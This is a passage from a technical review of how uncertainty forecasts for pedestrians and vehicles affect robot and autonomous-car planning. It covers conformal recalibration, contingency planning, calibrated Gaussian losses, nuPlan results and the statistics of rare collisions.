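In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, with a predictor that deliberately ignores this reaction. The target was 90% coverage. Regions calibrated once had a radius of about 0.54 m, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every change of plan also gave almost no coverage at first, because each new region was calibrated on reactions to the previous plan. Since this pedestrian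 moves away from the car, leaving the region need not mean a collision, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Their own method adds an allowance for the next change of plan:

$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert.$$

Here $q$ is the radius calibrated under the old plan, $\pi$ stands for the machine's commands, and $\beta$ limits how much the other agent's path can change when the commands change. The machine starts with a region known to be large enough, records how people react, shrinks the region a little and repeats. In the pedestrian test, the radius settled at about 0.78 m and the coverage stayed at the target.

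The new plan depends on the new radius, so the method needs a way to solve for both. One version assumes that changing the radius by 1 m moves the other agents by at most $\kappa$ metres. If $q$ is no larger than the old radius, the smallest safe choice is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa\,r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. The first radius was 8 m, the calibrated radius was 1.31 m and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The formula gives 3.82 m for the next round, and within a few rounds the radius fell to about 1 m. It settled even though the proof that it converges requires $\kappa$ below 1/3. All the methods avoided collisions, including those calibrated only once. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in the same environment, so they hardly changed their behaviour.

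The weakest assumption is that a small change in the machine's commands causes only a small change in other people's paths. A pedestrian at the kerb may decide to cross because a car slows slightly more than usual, and no modest $\beta$ covers the difference between crossing and waiting. The method also needs about 15,000 runs for each update to guarantee δ = 1% with 95% confidence, and this number grows as 1/δ².

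Binny and Dixit likewise recalibrate repeatedly, but they smooth the changes instead of adding an allowance for the worst reaction. They compared four methods in simulations where agents cross a circular area. Without conformal regions, 43% of two-agent runs and 35% of three-agent runs ended in a collision. The table shows the other three methods, which use conformal regions. Only one agent used these regions in the two-agent runs, while all agents used them in the three-agent runs. A miss means that an agent's position was outside its predicted region.

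| Method | Misses, two agents (target 15%) | Misses, three agents (target 10%) | Collisions, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

Calibrating once made the regions far too large in one setting and far too small in the other, so an engineer cannot assume that ignoring reactions errs on the safe side. Regions that are too large are also a problem, because a machine that finds no permitted path may stop. Repeated calibration came close to the target with three agents but slightly missed it, and when Binny and Dixit continued for more rounds, the regions began to change again. Their proof of convergence requires people's reactions to be weak enough that each round changes the regions less than the last, and the instability suggests that this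 condition did not hold.

### Resizing a region does not improve the forecast

A common objection to conformal prediction is that it only measures how bad a forecast is. Huang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for doing nothing to reduce uncertainty during training, so they add a training loss that rewards narrower spreads and adjust the radius only after training. Averaged over five existing predictors, this reduced predicted uncertainty by 25% and prediction error by 7%.

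Calibration is still worthwhile, although the objection is right about what resizing can do. A better forecast without calibrated regions can still be overconfident, and checking against new data is especially important for a network trained to output narrow spreads. Binny and Dixit's results support combining calibration with a better predictor. With three agents, retraining the predictor between calibrations cut the misses from 11.0% to 7.1% and removed the remaining collisions.

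The cyclist always takes the side that a parked van leaves open. If the network ignores the van, a valid 95% region has to cover both sides every time, and recalibration cannot remove the blocked side. Retraining the network to use the van's position lets the same procedure produce a single strip 1.2 m wide.

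## Checking whether better distributions prevent collisions

A forecast can prevent a collision only by changing what the machine does, so its effect on safety depends on the planner. An *open-loop* test compares forecasts with recorded movement without acting on them. In a *closed-loop* test, a planner acts on the forecasts and its actions affect what happens next, so a mistake at one step can make later steps harder. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that standard open-loop benchmarks cannot detect errors that build up this way, because they score a single forecast against a recorded future.

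### What replanning can correct

Frequent replanning can make a wrongly shaped distribution harmless. In example A, the Gaussian is centred behind the obstacle, although the cyclist always passes 2 m to one side or the other. Once the cyclist starts to swerve, only one side remains possible, and a new Gaussian can fit the cyclist's path well. A slow robot that waits until then loses a little time but avoids the collision.

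This only works if the machine still has room to react. Suppose a car at 15 m/s replans once a second, and another car at 10 m/s cuts in just after an update. The gap shrinks by up to 5 m before the next plan, and by another 2.1 m while the faster car brakes at 6 m/s² to match speeds, so the cars collide if the initial gap is less than 7.1 m. With ten updates a second, an initial gap of 2.6 m is enough to avoid a collision. In example B, the fitted Gaussian puts the risk of a cut-in at 6 in 100 billion, which is too low to make the planner keep either gap.

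### The freezing robot problem

Wide forecasts can cause the opposite failure, the *freezing robot problem*, which *Frozone* (2020) describes as a robot among pedestrians halting or oscillating indefinitely. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes it partly to forecasts so cautious that together they block every path.

If a pedestrian walks down the middle of a 4 m wide corridor towards a robot, and each is 0.5 m wide, the robot's centre can be at most 1.75 m from the middle and must be at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian's centre. This leaves 1.25 m for the safety margin. For δ = 1%, the margin for a Gaussian is 2.33 standard deviations, so the robot can pass only if the standard deviation is below 0.54 m. A Gaussian that covers two manoeuvres often has a larger standard deviation, such as the 2.02 m in example A.

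Better forecasts do not fully solve the problem. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, earlier researchers argued that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's exact path if its planner doesn't model how people and robots make way for each other. In a dense crowd, a gap may open only after the robot moves towards it.

Govindarajan (2021), in *Adaptive Prediction and Planning for Safe and Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a similar problem for cars, where growing uncertainty leaves fewer permitted commands until the best choice is often to slow down and wait. One remedy in the thesis shrinks the predicted regions while another driver behaves as forecast and enlarges them when the driver does not. In illustrative runs at a simulated junction, the car turned left sooner with this method than with large fixed regions when the other driver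 was predictable. It also avoided a collision with an erratic driver that occurred with small fixed regions.

### Preparing a plan for each mode

*Contingency planning* prepares a separate response for each mode. *RACP* (Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver at a junction who may yield or turn left across the machine's path. A single plan that is safe in both cases brakes immediately. A contingency planner instead finds a short first section that is safe in both cases, followed by a separate continuation for each.

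Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, write this as

$$\min\sum_s\pi_s\sum_k J(\mathbf z_{k,s},\mathbf u_{k,s}),\qquad \mathbf u_{k,i}=\mathbf u_{k,j}\ \text{for all branches } i,j \text{ and steps } k\le k_b.$$

Each branch $s$ has a probability $\pi_s$, and $J$ is the cost of the machine's state $\mathbf z$ and command $\mathbf u$ at step $k$. The equality makes all branches share commands until the branching step $k_b, by which time the planner expects to know which mode is happening. The collision constraints apply in every branch regardless of its probability. If the network underestimates a rare mode's probability tenfold, the constraints still protect the machine as long as that mode has a branch. But when there are too many branches, the planner keeps only the most probable ones.

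A planner can delay choosing between plans only for a limited time. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop. If it is 25 m from the point where the paths cross, it has 1.25 s to find out what the other driver is doing before it must brake. In one junction scene, Bouzidi and colleagues' planner needed 1.7 s to identify the mode but could delay the choice for only 0.9 s, so it replaced the faster option with a more cautious one. Mustafa and colleagues found that branching earlier made the car faster but riskier. With a five-second horizon and branching at two seconds or less, their planner could not always find a path within its 5% risk limit.

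Bouzidi and colleagues compared several planners in 100 simulated merges among three other vehicles, using forecasts from the neural predictor MTR.

| Plan | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely path only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan for the four likeliest paths | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Contingency plan, two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

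The planners in the last two rows build their safe corridors in much the same way, so the drop in abandoned merges is good evidence for branching. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, since zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The result supports keeping separate modes but does not test the densities within them, because the planner uses only the central path of each mode and not the predicted spread around it.

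*CoPlanner* (2025) criticises contingency planners for typically treating the forecasts of other agents as fixed, although those agents may respond to the autonomous vehicle. Its planner generates the movements of all the vehicles together, with a shared first section followed by several alternative continuations.

### A Gaussian trained to be calibrated

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues keep the single Gaussian and change how the network learns its width. For each time step, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance between every pedestrian's forecast and true position. They smooth these values to estimate the share $\hat F(c)$ below each level $c$, because a plain count changes in jumps and gives training no useful derivative. For correct Gaussians, this share is $1-e^{-c/2}$, as in the chi-squared test. The loss is

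$$L=\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\hat F(c_j)-\left(1-e^{-c_j/2}\right)\right|+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\boldsymbol\mu_i-\mathbf y_i|.$$

The first term compares the two shares at $k$ levels, and the second rewards accurate means for the $N$ pedestrians. The weight $\beta$ is between 1 and 4, depending on the network.

They trained four architectures on four pedestrian scenes, using both this loss and the NLL, which gave 16 pairings of architecture and scene. They then placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians in 44 to 108 scenarios per scene. The table shows the published rates averaged over the pairings.

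| Outcome | NLL | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| Collided | 15.3% | 12.6% |
| Froze | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With the new loss, the success rate rose in 10 pairings, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1. This count alone is weak evidence, because 15 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

The link between calibration and success is more convincing than the count. In ten pairings, the average gap between stated and observed coverage fell by more than 0.035. Success rose in nine of these and did not change in the other. Success fell in five of the remaining six, where calibration improved less or got worse. The 0.035 cut-off was chosen after the fact, but Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also conclude that planning improved mainly where calibration improved substantially. The robot spent a smaller share of its time within 0.6 m of a pedestrian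 in 14 of the 16 pairings, but it took longer to reach its goal in 13.

Predictions with a larger position error can still lead to fewer collisions. On the ETH scene, the new loss raised DSTIGCN's average error from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, but collisions fell from 20% to 9%. The robot also took twice as long.

Collisions remained common, at 7 to 21% with the new loss and 5 to 29% with the NLL. The planner's collision threshold of 0.2 hardly constrained the robot. If a forecast has the same spread in every direction, a distance of 0.54 m between the robot and the predicted mean is always enough to meet the threshold under the published settings, and a separate rule already keeps them 0.8 m apart. The threshold therefore affects only elongated forecasts, and calibration must influence the robot largely through a cost term that penalises small Mahalanobis distances. The experiment suggests that realistic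 widths help such a planner, but it does not show that the computed collision probabilities are right.

The new loss also pools pedestrians, so opposite errors can cancel out, as in the pooled tests. In principle, a network could almost eliminate the first term for the cyclist in example A by varying the width arbitrarily from scene to scene, even though every forecast would still peak behind the obstacle. Calibration also transferred poorly to new places. With the new loss, DSTIGCN's average calibration error was 0.056 when it trained on the scene used for testing and 0.152 when it trained on the other three scenes.

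### Mixture forecasts on nuPlan

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested Gaussian mixtures in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. It compared two predictors with nearly the same architecture, Trajectron++ and HAICU, and a baseline that assumed constant velocity with a fixed standard deviation of 14 cm. HAICU can also use the perception system's uncertainty about each object's type, but nuPlan does not supply this information.

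Their planner computes a separate path for each mode, and all the paths share only their first command. In each mode, it keeps the car clear of an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, allowing for the size of both vehicles. The simulated drivers reacted to the car. These are the results for an eight-second horizon:

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
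|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error, best of five | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| NLL (lower is better) | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Progress relative to the recorded driver | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision | 1.19 s | 2.52 s | 1.69 s |
| Overall driving score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everyone kept their current velocity. The study gives no collision rate, although nuPlan's overall score is zero for any scene with a collision that is the car's fault.

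HAICU had larger position errors than Trajectron++ but a better NLL, and the car drove better with it. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the distribution predicts planning performance better than point accuracy does. The difference in planning score is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it involves only two learned predictors. The conclusion is also weakened by the baseline, which had by far the worst NLL yet outscored Trajectron++ at eight seconds and also at three seconds (0.70 compared with 0.64). Neither NLL nor position error ranks all three predictors in the order of their planning scores. At eight seconds, the two learned predictors also had the same calibration error, 0.13.

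Shah and colleagues then multiplied every predicted covariance by a factor between 1/4 and 5. Much wider forecasts led to worse driving with both predictors. HAICU's score was 0.77 at a factor of 1/3, 0.73 without scaling and 0.64 at a factor of 5. They infer that its forecasts were too wide, but the gain from 0.73 to 0.77 is less than one standard error. They describe Trajectron++'s response as erratic, although its score fell fairly steadily as the forecasts widened, from 0.58 at the three smallest factors to 0.43 and 0.47 at the two largest.

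The planner may explain part of this. Its keep-out region is larger than necessary to guarantee the chosen probability, because another vehicle can leave the ellipse on the far side without hitting anything. Shah and colleagues incorrectly describe it as the smallest region that gives this guarantee. For a probability of 99%, the ellipse extends 3.03 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 would be enough beside a long, straight edge. Smaller covariances partly compensate for this extra margin. The scaling leaves the modes and their weights unchanged, so it tests the width of the forecast but not the number or position of its peaks.

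### Forecast accuracy and driving performance

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested neural predictors in 50 nuPlan scenes chosen because the car had to interact with other road users. They tested each predictor with two planners, one that uses only the most likely path and a contingency planner. The other road users repeated their recorded movements. In the table, the errors come from separate recordings, and the simple equations produced one path for the first planner and six for the contingency planner.

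| Forecast | Average error, best path | Collisions, most likely path only | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR with 86% fewer parameters | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| Simple motion equations | 3.89 m or 2.23 m | 18% | 4% |

One scene accounts for two percentage points, so this test cannot rank the predictors reliably. But it suggests that a few centimetres of accuracy matter less than the choice of planner. Driving performance with the contingency planner held up until the average error in the simulation exceeded about 1.3 m.

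The table is weaker evidence for contingency planning than it appears. A perfect forecast gives the contingency planner only one future to plan for, but the planner still reduced collisions from 12% to 2%. Other differences between the planners must explain that reduction. For example, the contingency planner first computes corridors of positions the car can safely reach and keeps the car inside them, which the other planner does not do. The car also drove more slowly with the contingency planner. The merging simulations better isolate the effect of branching.

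*Closing the Loop* also identifies a problem that appears only across successive forecasts. If two modes have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a small change can reverse their order, and a planner that follows the most likely mode will then switch plans. AutoBot, whose predicted paths changed the most between updates among the full-size networks, scored 0.585 with that planner and 0.790 with the contingency planner.

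In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Da, Isele and colleagues ran a larger test with 9,059 nuScenes scenes. Smaller position errors went with worse driving for all three neural predictors, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40. These correlations compare scenes, not predictors, so they do not show that less accurate predictors are safer. In slow traffic, for example, motion may be easy to forecast while the driving still scores badly for efficiency.

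The spread of the forecasts was no more reliable. Its correlation with driving performance was about −0.6 for two predictors and +0.6 for the third. Da and colleagues therefore propose a score that gives more weight to spread in critical scenes and to accuracy elsewhere. This score correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.27, so it explains at most 7% of the variation. Their measure of spread also merges all the modes into one covariance, so two separate peaks and a single wide Gaussian can get the same value even if only the two peaks match the behaviour.

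### Whether a calibrated Gaussian is enough

The argument for a calibrated Gaussian relies mostly on the pedestrian experiments. Many pedestrians have one likely path over the next few seconds, and a robot that replans often can correct a forecast before the error matters. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues show that better Gaussian widths can help such a robot without a more complex output distribution. But they leave mixtures to future work, so their results do not show that a Gaussian is as good as a mixture.

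Calibration cannot move the peak of a Gaussian, so in example A, a Gaussian centred at 0 m ranks the robot's two positions in the wrong order whatever its width. In the merging simulations, planning for only the most likely path also led to collisions, and finding one plan to cover several possible paths led to more abandoned merges.

Separate modes are therefore necessary when the machine must commit before it can see what the other agent has decided. A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops in half a metre, so it can often wait until the other agent's choice is clear. A car at 15 m/s needs almost 19 m even braking at 6 m/s², so a single calibrated Gaussian is a poor basis for its decisions at a junction. Calibration still matters when the modes are kept separate, because a planner that computes risk from a mixture depends on the mixture's weights and widths.

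None of these studies isolates the effect of the distribution's shape. A direct test would replace each mixture with the single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, then run the same scenes with the same planner. The test of hybrid probabilistic zonotopes compared two shapes, but its planner only decided whether to brake for an imaginary obstacle.

### Rare collisions

The simulated collision rates are far higher than in real traffic. In the pedestrian experiments, the robot collided in more than 10% of scenarios, while Waymo's driverless cars have about 6 × 10⁻⁸ injury crashes per ten-second horizon. The simulations deliberately use difficult scenes, and many of the collisions have ordinary causes, such as a planner that fails even with a perfect forecast. A reduction in the collision rate from 15% to 13% therefore shows little about how well the predictor handles the far tail.

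Testing more scenes becomes less practical when collisions are rare. A researcher needs about 270 independent scenes per predictor for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 15% to 7.5%. The four pedestrian datasets provide 268 scenarios in total. If the collision rate starts at 10⁻⁷, detecting a halving takes about 470 million ten-second runs per predictor, or 1.3 million hours of simulated driving.

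Adding more runs would not reveal behaviour missing from the simulator. Road users replayed from recordings cannot react to the machine. Simulated drivers can, but those in the merging test followed a standard formula for keeping speed and distance, which does not include suddenly cutting in without looking. An engineer can add such manoeuvres and count how often they cause a collision. If 3 out of 1,000 simulated cut-ins end in a collision and real cars cut in this way once in 10,000 horizons, the manoeuvre adds about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the collision risk per horizon. This estimate requires a realistic simulation of the cut-in and a separate measurement of how often it happens. The method covers only the manoeuvres that the engineer thought to include.
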